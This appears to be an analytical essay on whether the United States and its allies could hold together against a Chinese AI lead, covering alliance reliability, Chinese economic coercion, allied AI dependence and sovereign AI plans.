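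Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, writing about the United States after the Cold War, argue that other states stop balancing altogether once one state is far enough ahead. As Stuenkel (2015) summarizes their claim, the usual constraints on the leading state largely stop working at that point. The same reasoning would apply to China if its lead became extreme, since few governments would join a coalition they expected to lose.

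These theories can all be right if they describe Chinese leads of different sizes. The partners might leave Washington to deal with a small lead, unite against a larger one and come to terms with a very large one. The coalition would then hold together best against a medium-sized lead. If the lead grew within months, it could pass through that middle range before most parliaments had voted on a response.

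The Asian partners are also less able to resist China by themselves. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* describes a common argument that China's neighbors are not strong enough to balance against it without the United States. Japan, South Korea and Australia together spend less than half as much on their armed forces as China does, which supports this argument.

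### Historical tests of balancing

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined whether the pattern holds elsewhere by comparing eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, including Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. It found no general tendency toward balance, and in several cases one state conquered or dominated the rest.

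*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) contains the full case studies and a survey of a much longer period. In that survey, systems with a balance of power were about as common as systems that one state dominated.

Ancient China shows how a strong state can defeat a stronger group. By the third century BCE, seven large kingdoms were competing there. Some of them allied several times against Qin, the most aggressive, but the other six often distrusted one another as much as they feared Qin. Qin bribed their ministers, offered separate deals and attacked them one at a time, and it conquered the last of them in 221 BCE.

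States also seem to respond differently to land powers and sea powers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that over the last five centuries, European states frequently allied against a state that threatened to dominate the continent but much less often against the world's leading sea power. As naval and economic strength became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), found that even on land, great powers united only against states that came close to dominating Europe.

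China could look like either kind of power. It has a disputed border with India and claims Taiwan, so to both it resembles the land powers that provoked coalitions. Germany or Brazil might see a Chinese AI lead as more like British naval supremacy, a source of useful services from a distant country. The European members might therefore stay out of a coalition that the Asian members thought essential.

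None of these cases is very close to the present one. Today's coalition has nuclear weapons and alliances that have lasted 75 years, advantages that the kingdoms that fell to Qin lacked. But Qin's armies were easier to recognize as a threat than an AI lead would be. The historical studies also count military alliances, and provide little evidence about whether states would withhold machines or chips.

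### How often allies keep their promises

A coalition that already has treaties should be more reliable than one that has to form in a crisis. Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues examined alliances from 1816 to 1944 and found that members kept their promises about three-quarters of the time when a war required them to act. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states were more likely to break their promises if their power or political system had changed since they signed. Democracies were more likely to keep their promises, which favors the coalition, but great powers were less likely to.

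Later work is less encouraging. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, extended the period to 2003 and found that states kept only half of their commitments. They kept 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterward.

These rates probably make alliances look less reliable than they are. An attacker tends to choose victims whose allies it expects to stay out, so the data contain many doubtful promises and few firm ones. The rates also leave out promises that prevent wars, and nobody attacked a NATO member's territory in Europe during the Cold War. But Leeds's finding about changes in power is a bad sign for this coalition. Most of its treaties were signed between 1949 and 1960, when China was poor, and a large Chinese AI lead would change the balance of power further.

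The rates also show how fragile an effort can be when it needs every member. Suppose that a chip embargo depends on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that each has a three-in-four chance of holding firm. If their decisions were independent, all three would hold firm only 42 percent of the time. If each had a one-in-two chance, the figure would be about 13 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because the countries' decisions would influence one another and keeping up an embargo is a smaller commitment than going to war.

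### Why pressure on one member divides the others

China has more experience with economic pressure than with war. It usually targets one country, which bears the full cost of resisting even though the whole coalition benefits.

Suppose ten countries refuse to sell China an essential machine. The refusal is worth $3 billion a year to each of them, but it fails if any one of them gives in. China then boycotts one of the ten, which costs that country $10 billion a year. If the country gives in, it saves $10 billion and loses $3 billion, so it is $7 billion better off. But the ten countries together lose $30 billion of benefits to save $10 billion of trade.

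The other nine could prevent this by sending the victim $1 billion each. All ten countries would then be $2 billion better off than if the embargo failed. But each of the nine would rather let the other eight pay.

Companies in the other nine countries may also profit from the boycott by taking over the victim's sales. Their governments would then have to restrain their own exporters, who vote and lobby at home, as well as compensate the victim.

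### South Korea, Australia, Lithuania and Japan

The political scientist Victor Cha told a US House committee in *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics* that China had targeted 18 countries and more than 120 companies since 2008. A newer data set has more than 600 cases, according to *China's Weaponization of Trade* (2026), a Georgetown University page about a book Cha co-wrote. Four of the best-known disputes involved members of the broad coalition.

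| Target | Trade affected | Concessions | Help from allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2016–17 | Tourism, Lotte's shops, entertainment; estimated loss of $7.5 billion in 2017 | Promised no further missile batteries and no military alliance with Japan and the United States | Little beyond statements |
| Australia, from 2020 | Barley, wine, beef, coal, lobster and others; about $14 billion of yearly exports | Kept its policies, but suspended two trade complaints while China reviewed its tariffs | Diplomatic support, while allied exporters took some of its sales |
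| Lithuania, from 2021 | Exports to China fell by 91 percent, but had been only about 1 percent of the total | Kept Taiwan's office and its name | EU trade complaint, American export credit, Taiwanese loans and investment |
| Japan, from late 2025 | Tourism, seafood, goods with military uses; estimated loss of $14 billion a year from tourism | None by early 2026 | American diplomatic support |

South Korea angered China in 2016 by agreeing to host THAAD, an American missile-defense system. China said the system's radar could see into Chinese territory. The retail group Lotte had provided the land, and Chinese inspectors closed most of its supermarkets in China. Beijing also stopped group tours, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by nearly half in 2017. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated that the dispute would cost South Korea more than eight times as much as it cost China.

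In October 2017 South Korea said that it would accept no more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile-defense network and would not form a three-way military alliance with Japan and the United States. China failed to get the existing battery removed, but it obtained promises that limited how closely South Korea would work with the United States and Japan in the future.

The longer-term effect was less favorable to China. South Korea's Democratic Party had traditionally preferred to balance between China and the United States. *Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of seven American alliances for the Carnegie Endowment, found that the dispute persuaded the party to put the American alliance first.

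Australia had more ways to resist. China restricted imports of Australian goods after Prime Minister Scott Morrison called for an inquiry into the origin of COVID-19, but it kept buying Australian iron ore, which its steel mills could not replace. Barley and coal producers found other buyers. In the year to mid-2021, according to the Australian treasurer, sales of the targeted goods to China fell by A$5.4 billion and sales elsewhere rose by A$4.4 billion. Winemakers did much worse, because few other countries wanted so much expensive red wine. Australia joined AUKUS while the restrictions were in place, and China removed the last major ones at the end of 2024.

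Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name instead of the usual "Taipei." Because Lithuania sold so little to China, Beijing also put pressure on foreign companies, including German ones that used Lithuanian parts, which made the dispute a problem for larger EU members. Taiwan offered Lithuania a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, and the United States offered up to $600 million in export credit. Together these were worth several times Lithuania's yearly exports to China, though most of the money was loans. The EU complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2022 but suspended the case two years later. The office kept its name, but the pressure divided Lithuania's leaders, with the president calling the name a mistake within weeks of the opening.

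The dispute with Japan is the most relevant to a war over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. China advised its citizens not to visit Japan, and 45 percent fewer of them visited in December than a year earlier. China also stopped imports of Japanese seafood and in January 2026 banned exports to Japan of civilian goods that the Japanese military could use. Takaichi did not withdraw the statement and won a large majority in February.

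Japan's partners did not respond together. The American ambassador supported Takaichi in public, but The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump had privately advised her not to provoke Beijing. Tokyo denied the report. South Korea, which had received little help against Chinese pressure in 2017, gave Japan little in 2026. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, declined to take sides and visited Beijing in January.

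Political scientists draw different conclusions from such cases. Daniel Drezner notes that most countries China has targeted have made no major changes in their alignment and offered symbolic gestures at best. Cha thinks coercion works because it silences people who might otherwise have acted. He points out that South Korea and Germany said nothing when China imposed its security law on Hong Kong, and that Brazil did not exclude Huawei from its mobile networks for fear of losing trade.

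Both can be right, since a government can stand by one decision and avoid the next. But silence is hard to interpret, because Seoul and Berlin had other reasons to avoid a quarrel over Hong Kong. For a coalition facing a Chinese AI lead, the avoidance of new decisions would be the more dangerous effect. Japan could stay in the alliance and still give China what it needed by postponing the next set of controls on chip-making tools.

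### The rare-earth controls of 2025

In these four disputes China applied pressure mostly by refusing to buy goods. In 2025 it put pressure on many countries at once by withholding exports. On April 4, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for cars, drones and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply.

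The licenses applied to buyers everywhere, so countries that had no part in the tariff dispute suffered too. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

In October China went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, even if the products were made outside China. The American foreign direct product rule works similarly. Beijing also planned to review sales of rare earths for making the most advanced chips case by case, which could have given it some control over other countries' supply of AI hardware.

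Washington retreated twice. In May it restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licenses. In November it suspended a new rule for a year that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by those already on it. China suspended its October rules for the same period but kept the April licensing system. According to Stanford FSI, Doshi argues that this was the first time a country had used an export control to force open another country's market.

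The retreat is hard to explain by weak members or free riding, because the United States, the strongest member, gave way. American companies could not replace the rare-earth magnets within months, while the benefits of restricting chip-design software would have taken years to appear. In a crisis over AI, China could again offer rare earths in exchange for the chips or tools it needed most.

Chinese pressure on many countries at once gave them, to some extent, a common interest in resisting it. The United States signed minerals agreements with Australia and Japan in October 2025, and Stanford FSI reports that Vice President JD Vance has since called for a trading bloc of allies to break China's hold on critical minerals. But in the short run, each government and company applied to Beijing for its own licenses, so China could decide whose factories reopened first.

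In the same month, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November. China's pressure worked in a dispute over cheap car chips, and similar pressure could matter a great deal if Beijing ever used it to obtain ASML's EUV machines.

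New refineries will reduce this weakness slowly. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first outside China to produce separated dysprosium oxide, at its plant in Malaysia. But Chivvis and colleagues note that Australia still sends much of what it mines to China for refining. Until that changes, Australian ore adds less to the coalition's security than its volume suggests.

### Collective resilience and an economic Article 5

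*Collective Resilience* (Cha, 2023) proposes that the victims deter China by threatening to retaliate together. If Beijing restricted trade with one member, all of them would stop selling China some of the goods it can hardly get elsewhere.

The congressional testimony gives figures for two possible groups. Each category covers goods for which China relies on the listed suppliers for more than the stated share of its imports.

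| Yearly exports to China | More than 70% dependent | More than 90% dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 18 countries that China has targeted | $46 billion | $12 billion |
| G7 countries and Australia (2022) | $37 billion, almost 400 goods | $7.5 billion, almost 160 goods |

Some of these goods matter to industry. Japan supplies more than 90 percent of China's imported silver powder, which goes into solar panels. Others matter little, such as whiskey, brandy and Kentucky bluegrass seed for soccer fields. Cha accepts that China could replace some of them at a cost, but argues that many shortages at once would be inconvenient enough to deter it.

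Inconveniencing China might be enough to protect Australian wine, but it would not be enough if China thought an AI lead could decide its contest with the United States. The $46 billion is about a ninth of what China spends on imported chips each year. For AI, China most needs lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, and the main suppliers, the Netherlands and South Korea, are not in the G7. Cha prefers the G7 countries because they are too large for China to easily coerce one by one and have already resisted some of its pressure. A group built to offset an AI lead would need the Netherlands and South Korea more than it needed Italy or Canada.

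The coalition already withholds much of the best AI technology, so it has less left to threaten to cut off. China can still make that threat with rare earths, because it normally sells them and can stop at any time.

A threat to retaliate also has to be believable. Cha expects free riding and expects small states to worry that China would single them out as the weakest link. If China boycotted Lithuania, a Japanese company would have to give up sales to punish Beijing for something that had not hurt Japan. Katada (2026) objects that retaliation is the wrong remedy for lopsided dependence and that countries should instead expand their networks of trading partners. Australia's barley farmers did this successfully. Cha would reply that diversification limits the damage but does nothing to stop China from trying again, and it did not help Australian winemakers much.

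Doshi wants what Stanford FSI calls an "economic Article 5," under which all allies would respond when China coerced one of them. But Chinese coercion is often informal, such as travel advice, slow customs checks or sudden reports of pests in a shipment, and Beijing can deny that it is political. The allies would have to agree on what had happened before they could agree on a response, a problem that NATO seldom has. In 2023 the G7 set up a platform for members to consult one another about coercion, but it does not oblige them to act.

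The EU has the only binding arrangement, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Drafting began before the dispute over Lithuania, and the law took effect in December 2023. The European Commission has up to four months to investigate a case. The member governments then normally have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it amounts to coercion. That decision requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If talks with the offending country fail, the EU can raise tariffs, limit investment or exclude foreign companies from public contracts.

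No single government can veto a response under this procedure, so China could not block one by winning over one member. But it might take half a year for negotiations to begin, and the EU had never used the law by early 2026. Large members may also vote against acting. Chivvis and colleagues note that Germany opposed EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024, largely because its carmakers feared retaliation.

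Compensating the victim would be simpler than punishing China and would address the problem more directly. The estimated loss to Japan from the travel boycott, $14 billion a year, is about 0.02 percent of the other members' combined GDP at market exchange rates. A fund of that size could support any single member through a typical Chinese boycott, though it would need rules to stop governments from picking quarrels at the others' expense. The members would also need shared stockpiles of magnets, because money cannot replace missing supplies if nobody else makes them.

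### Who would join a Taiwan war or a technology embargo

Carnegie's audit gives the most detailed account of what individual allies would do. Chivvis and colleagues rated seven allies on eight kinds of help against China, based on what each could contribute and how willing it would be. They acknowledge that the ratings are judgments. The table summarizes their findings on the two kinds that would matter most here. It includes the Philippines, which belongs to none of the three groupings but has bases close to Taiwan.

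| Ally | In a war over Taiwan | In a technology embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Hosts the most important American bases; its own role would depend on how the war began | Controls key tools and materials, but allows more exports than Washington does |
| Australia | Bases, intelligence and perhaps combat forces; has promised nothing | Very likely to cooperate, but makes few of the products in question |
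| South Korea | Reluctant; keeps its forces ready for North Korea | Has tightened its rules, but its memory makers have large factories in China |
| Philippines | Well-placed bases, though American access in a war is not certain | Little to withhold |
| Britain | Intelligence and a small military role | Has valuable chip designs, but wants better relations with Beijing |
| France | Sanctions likely; its Pacific bases are far away and lightly equipped | Limits some Chinese access, but wants to stay independent of Washington |
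| Germany | Sanctions likely; very few forces to send | Supplies chemicals and parts for chip-making; only somewhat likely to cooperate |

Public opinion is divided even in the countries that would matter most. In a 2023 poll, 56 percent of Australians opposed military involvement if China invaded Taiwan and 42 percent supported it, down from 51 percent a year earlier. In another survey, about 42 percent of South Koreans accepted that American forces in their country could support Taiwan's defense from the rear, while about a quarter wanted those forces to deal only with North Korea.

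Japan would matter more than any other ally. O’Brien warns that if Japan and South Korea stood aside completely, defending Taiwan might not be worth attempting. Without Japanese bases, American forces would have to rely more on Guam, which is over 1,000 miles farther from the Chinese coast. Takaichi's statement, made a month after the audit appeared, suggests that Japan's government is now more ready to fight. Parliament would still have to approve the use of force, normally in advance, and China's response to the statement showed that it could punish Japan for even talking about fighting.

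O'Brien also contrasts these doubts with North Korea's behavior in the Ukraine war, which shows that a poor but fully committed ally can contribute more than a rich, hesitant one. North Korea has one of the poorest economies in the world, yet it gave Russia more artillery shells than Europe and the United States together had given Ukraine, and it sent soldiers to fight.

Joining an embargo would be easier for the allies than joining a war, but for some it would be almost as hard. Samsung's factory in Xi'an makes 15 percent of the world's NAND chips, which store data in phones and computers, and SK Hynix makes about 40 percent of its DRAM, or working memory, in China. Beijing could close or seize these plants if Seoul joined a stricter embargo. Japanese toolmakers would lose nearly half of their foreign sales, since China's share of Japan's exports of chip-making equipment rose from 39 to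 47 percent during the 2024 fiscal year. But Tokyo also has its own reason to cooperate, because it wants to revive Japan's chip industry and regards China's as a rival.

By contrast, most of the German companies that the German Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed in 2024 planned to invest more there. One toolmaker, SÜSS MicroTec, even cut its number of American suppliers to avoid American export controls. If Washington tightened the rules further, other companies might do the same, and the coalition would gradually lose control over their products.

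The audit leaves out the Netherlands, Taiwan and India, which limits what it can show about an embargo. It also describes the world in 2025, when American AI was ahead. Chivvis and colleagues expect France and Germany to support severe sanctions if they thought China had started a war over Taiwan. If China took the lead in AI, they would have no such event to respond to. China could also make their decision harder by beginning with something ambiguous, such as customs inspections of ships bound for Taiwan or a cyberattack that nobody could trace with certainty.

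## Dependence on the United States

The coalition could lose almost any other member and still outweigh China, but losing the United States would completely change the comparison. The United States supplies most of the broad coalition's AI compute, over half of its military spending and its leading models. Without it, the partners could offset a Chinese software lead of no more than a few months. The Netherlands could do great harm by selling EUV machines to China, but no other member matters as much as the United States in AI, economic and military terms at once.

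### Withdrawal and coercion

The United States could fail its partners by withdrawing. It could bring its troops home, stay out of a war over Taiwan or make a separate deal with Beijing. It could also stay and exploit their dependence by threatening to cut off AI, weapons or access to its market unless they made concessions.

Washington might withdraw for fear that an ally would drag it into a war. Chivvis and colleagues expect that risk to grow if American power declines, because adversaries would act more boldly and start more crises. A Chinese lead in AI would be such a decline, so it could make the United States more cautious when its partners most needed its support.

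Many partners now fear both that the United States will withdraw and that it will coerce them, and precautions against one danger tend to make the other worse. Governments that fear withdrawal try to tie the United States closer, for example by hosting its troops and buying its weapons. Buying those weapons also exposes them to coercion, because an air force that flies American jets needs American spare parts and software for decades. Governments that fear coercion therefore want fewer American systems, but buying fewer can weaken their ties to the United States.

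### American conduct in 2025 and 2026

| Date | American action | Partners' response |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | Tariffs on most imports, then deals at 15% for the EU, Japan and South Korea | The EU prepared retaliation but did not use it; Japan promised $550 billion of investment and South Korea $350 billion |
| August 2025 | Tariffs of 50% on many Indian goods, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil | Modi visited China; a deal in February 2026 cut the rate to 18% |
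| From November 2025 | Limited support for Japan in its quarrel with Beijing | Tokyo kept its position on Taiwan and denied a report that Trump had urged restraint |
| January 2026 | Threat of tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland | Denmark refused to give up the island, and EU governments discussed retaliation; Trump dropped the threat within days |
| February 2026 | Meeting in Washington on critical minerals, where Vance proposed a trading bloc | 54 countries attended |
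| June 2026 | Order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models | EU protest and new calls for independent AI |
| 2025–26 | Tariff war with Canada | Canada admitted some Chinese electric cars and sought a closer partnership with the EU |

In their tariff deals, governments promised large investments to keep access to the American market. Japan's promised investment equals about an eighth of its yearly GDP, and South Korea's about a sixth. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorize them, but Trump used other laws to impose new ones.

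The Greenland dispute went differently. The United States was threatening territory that belonged to Denmark, a NATO member it had promised to defend. European governments mostly stood together, and Trump gave way. Their unity may not have been the only reason, since financial markets had fallen and NATO's secretary general had offered talks on Arctic security.

American troop cuts have been smaller than threatened. In October 2025 the US Army said it would not replace a brigade based mainly in Romania, whose government stressed that about 1,000 Americans would stay. Doshi, writing during the war with Iran that began in February 2026, notes that Trump had also suggested withdrawing troops from Germany. Congress had already made large cuts harder. A December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to justify keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days, and similarly protects the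 28,500 in South Korea.

Washington has also started projects that need its allies. Besides the minerals meeting and Pax Silica, it has turned to Finland for icebreakers and is exploring partnerships with South Korean firms to modernize its navy. *The US needs 'allied scale' to counter China* (Browne, 2026) argues that these projects are too scattered to form a strategy, because nothing connects them to tariffs, regulation or shared resources.

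### Public trust in the United States and China

Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February 8 and May 13, 2026, about 1,170 per country on average. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people called the United States a "very" or "somewhat" reliable partner to their country. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares how many had a favorable opinion of the United States and of China.

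| Percent of adults | US a reliable partner, 2022 | US a reliable partner, 2026 | Favorable to US, 2026 | Favorable to China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76 | 59 | 50 | 11 |
| South Korea | 83 | 57 | 45 | 28 |
| India | – | – | 45 | 23 |
| Australia | 79 | 37 | 24 | 31 |
| Poland | 85 | 57 | 49 | 39 |
| Britain | 82 | 49 | 41 | 46 |
| Germany | 83 | 39 | 27 | 33 |
| Netherlands | 88 | 41 | 25 | 34 |
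| France | 62 | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| Canada | 83 | 35 | 33 | 44 |

Pew's comparison over time leaves out India.

Most of this change is recent. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favorable view of the United States fell from 48 percent in 2025 to 36 percent in 2026, while China's rose from 38 to 46 percent. The two powers were about level in Pew's wider 2025 survey, in which people preferred the United States in eight of 24 countries and China in seven, according to infonews.ca's *Global views of China and Xi improve*.

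The war with Iran probably explains some of the drop. Most of the interviews took place after it began, and Wike and colleagues found that opinion of the United States worsened in some countries as the fighting went on. Trump's handling of tariffs was also unpopular, with approval from only 8 percent of Germans, 14 percent of South Koreans, 15 percent of Japanese and 18 percent of Indians.

The results are better for the coalition in Asia than in Europe. Japan, South Korea and India, which are near China, still clearly prefer the United States, as Walt's theory of threats would predict. Australia is the exception. South Korea's preference may be weakening, since confidence in Trump "to do the right thing regarding world affairs" fell there from 33 to 22 percent in a year, while confidence in Xi Jinping rose from 15 to 25 percent.

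Public distrust of the United States makes it harder for a government to ask voters to accept losses for an American strategy, but public opinion does not directly decide policy. The Dutch now view China more favorably than the United States, and their government still refuses to let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

### American clouds, chips and models

Partners depend on the United States for AI models, rented computing and chips, and how quickly a cutoff would hurt depends on which of these is cut off. An American developer can stop serving its models to a foreign customer within hours. An American cloud company can cut off rented computing about as quickly, even if the data center is in Europe. Chips that a partner has already installed keep working, so a ban on new ones would hurt only gradually, as the old ones fell behind.

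Licensing can deepen this dependence. The chip rule of November 2026 exempts qualifying American companies from its license requirement for Singapore, so an American cloud company can expand there more easily than a local one. BIS announced the rule on November 15, the same day that Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

Access to the strongest models has been less predictable. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls that foreign diplomats were frustrated because the first participants were all American.

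On June 2 Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries access to Claude Mythos. The countries include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and Sweden, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites the Financial Times. The recipients included Japan's government and several Japanese financial institutions (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*).

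Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says each organization had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, describes the model as a restricted research preview that prioritizes defensive cybersecurity. Partners could use it to find flaws in their own software, but they did not receive a copy to run themselves.

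Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company shut the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government's letter gave no details.

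Some organizations kept the older Mythos Preview. Others lost access, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, which cites Bloomberg. The US government first let about 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). It lifted the restrictions on June 30, less than three weeks after imposing them.

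Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. He thinks officials reacted hastily to a security problem with the only tool they had, and that a president who wanted to coerce allies could find ways that did less damage to American companies. This is plausible, since the order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones. But partners must plan for what Washington can do as well as what it intended, and the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, as Axios points out in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

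The US government has made no firm promise since then. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, asked for guaranteed access to chips and models when he came to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but did not get it. The G7 discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in June. In August the administration completed a framework for releasing new models but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still do not know whether the framework prevents sharing models with foreign governments.

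According to Reiners, France dropped its objections to Pax Silica only after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, including those on ASML's machines. Europe therefore keeps control over exports of these machines, the coalition's most important chokepoint, which gives it some bargaining power but makes an embargo on China less certain.

### Plans for independent AI

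Before the June order, 46 governments were already paying for about 135 projects in "sovereign AI," meaning AI that a country can control itself, by Kerry's count. The order strengthened this movement. The European Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026), and Austria wanted the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026).

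European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories," or large computing centers. The table compares them with Asian plans. The gigawatt figures come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. Many of the sites have only been announced.

| | Money | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU | About €30 billion for the gigafactories | Seven sites, originally planned with about 100,000 advanced chips each |
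| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Several planned sites of hundreds of megawatts |
| South Korea | About ₩10 trillion ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised in 2025; announced sites of 3 and 1 gigawatts |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years from 2024 | About 38,000 chips for rent at subsidized prices; announced sites totaling 5 gigawatts |

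Seven gigafactories of the original size would hold 700,000 chips. If each chip matched Google's TPUv7, the chips would provide as much compute as about 1.6 million H100s, nearly as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But if the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, that would be about 1 percent of the total by the end of 2027.

Private projects add more capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's AI data centers will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. But Europe's share of the world total would rise only from 5 percent to a peak of 8 percent in 2028, then fall to just over 5 percent, because other countries are building too. A much more ambitious policy might raise the share to 15 percent by 2031, mostly by reducing the American share.

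Nearly all these plans rely on American-designed chips, so they reduce dependence on American clouds and models more than on American hardware. They could still be worth the money as insurance. Suppose American AI adds $100 billion a year to a country's output, and a domestic substitute would save $40 billion of that in a year without access to American AI. If the substitute costs $4 billion a year, it pays for itself when the chance of a year-long cutoff is above one in ten. The order in June lasted less than three weeks, but it led governments to raise their estimates of that chance.

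National models that make sense for each country may not help the coalition much, because the quality of its best model depends on its strongest single effort. The data centers would be more useful, since partners could run American models in them or lend them to a joint project.

### Staying, hedging or forming another group

Doshi thinks the alliances can recover. They survived quarrels over Vietnam, the end of the dollar's link to gold in 1971 and the invasion of Iraq, and some partnerships grew stronger after Trump's first term. He also expects dependence to hold the system together. Europe may need the American market more as it sells less to China, allies may rely more on American AI, and their rearmament requires American weapons. He proposes a bargain in which allies invest in American industry in return for access to American technology and markets.

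Events partly support Doshi. Several European governments signed up to Pax Silica in the same month that Washington cut them off from Fable, and Asian allies have kept investing in the United States. But the Asian allies made their investment deals under tariff threats, and the deals did not guarantee them access to AI, so they were only half of Doshi's bargain. His comparison with the quarrels over Vietnam and Iraq also has an important limit, because no rival power was then offering America's allies a cheap substitute for its best technology.

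China now offers an alternative to American models. Reiners warns that Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models irresistible, because they perform almost as well as American ones and cost much less to run. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls such models an attractive backup for some uses, but he does not think any country comes close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make Washington reconsider.

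That judgment depends on American AI being ahead. If China had the best models, Washington could no longer threaten to cut partners off from the best AI. It would need their chips, factories and forces more, but would have less to offer in return.

Most partners will probably hedge rather than change sides. Browne observes that China is not a safe alternative, because it is closing its markets to Western companies while its exports threaten Western industries. In October 2026 France and Germany were pushing for a new EU tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't."

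Middle powers, countries that cannot match the United States or China alone, could also gain influence by working together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for this kind of cooperation at Davos in January 2026, during the Greenland dispute. By October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership to strengthen their bargaining power and look for alternatives to American AI.

The group could bargain better than its members can separately, because it might include the makers of EUV machines and of most high-bandwidth memory. But it would be a poor substitute for the United States against China. Europe 2031 projects that all countries other than the United States and China will together have about 16 percent of the world's AI compute, measured by power use, around 2031, compared with about 15 percent for China. The 16 percent includes the Gulf states and Brazil, which might not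 join.

### Dominance in American hands

If a coalition relied on American AI to offset a Chinese lead, the United States could become dominant instead. By the same forecast, the United States would have a little under 70 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031. If automated research then gave American developers a decisive lead, other countries, including those that had helped create it, would depend on American restraint.

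Some Americans have a similar fear about their own government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the president now decides who may use the most powerful models and when, though no law authorizes this. After the order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants public rules and court review. American companies and voters can at least press for these, while foreign governments have no vote in American elections and would have little standing in American courts.

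The reply is that the United States has had military superiority over its allies for 80 years and has usually let them refuse its requests. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and suffered little for it. Many governments would also trust American courts and elections to limit a president more than they would trust the Chinese Communist Party to limit itself. But the threats over Greenland weakened the argument based on past restraint, and an AI lead could give Washington more power over its allies than it has ever had.

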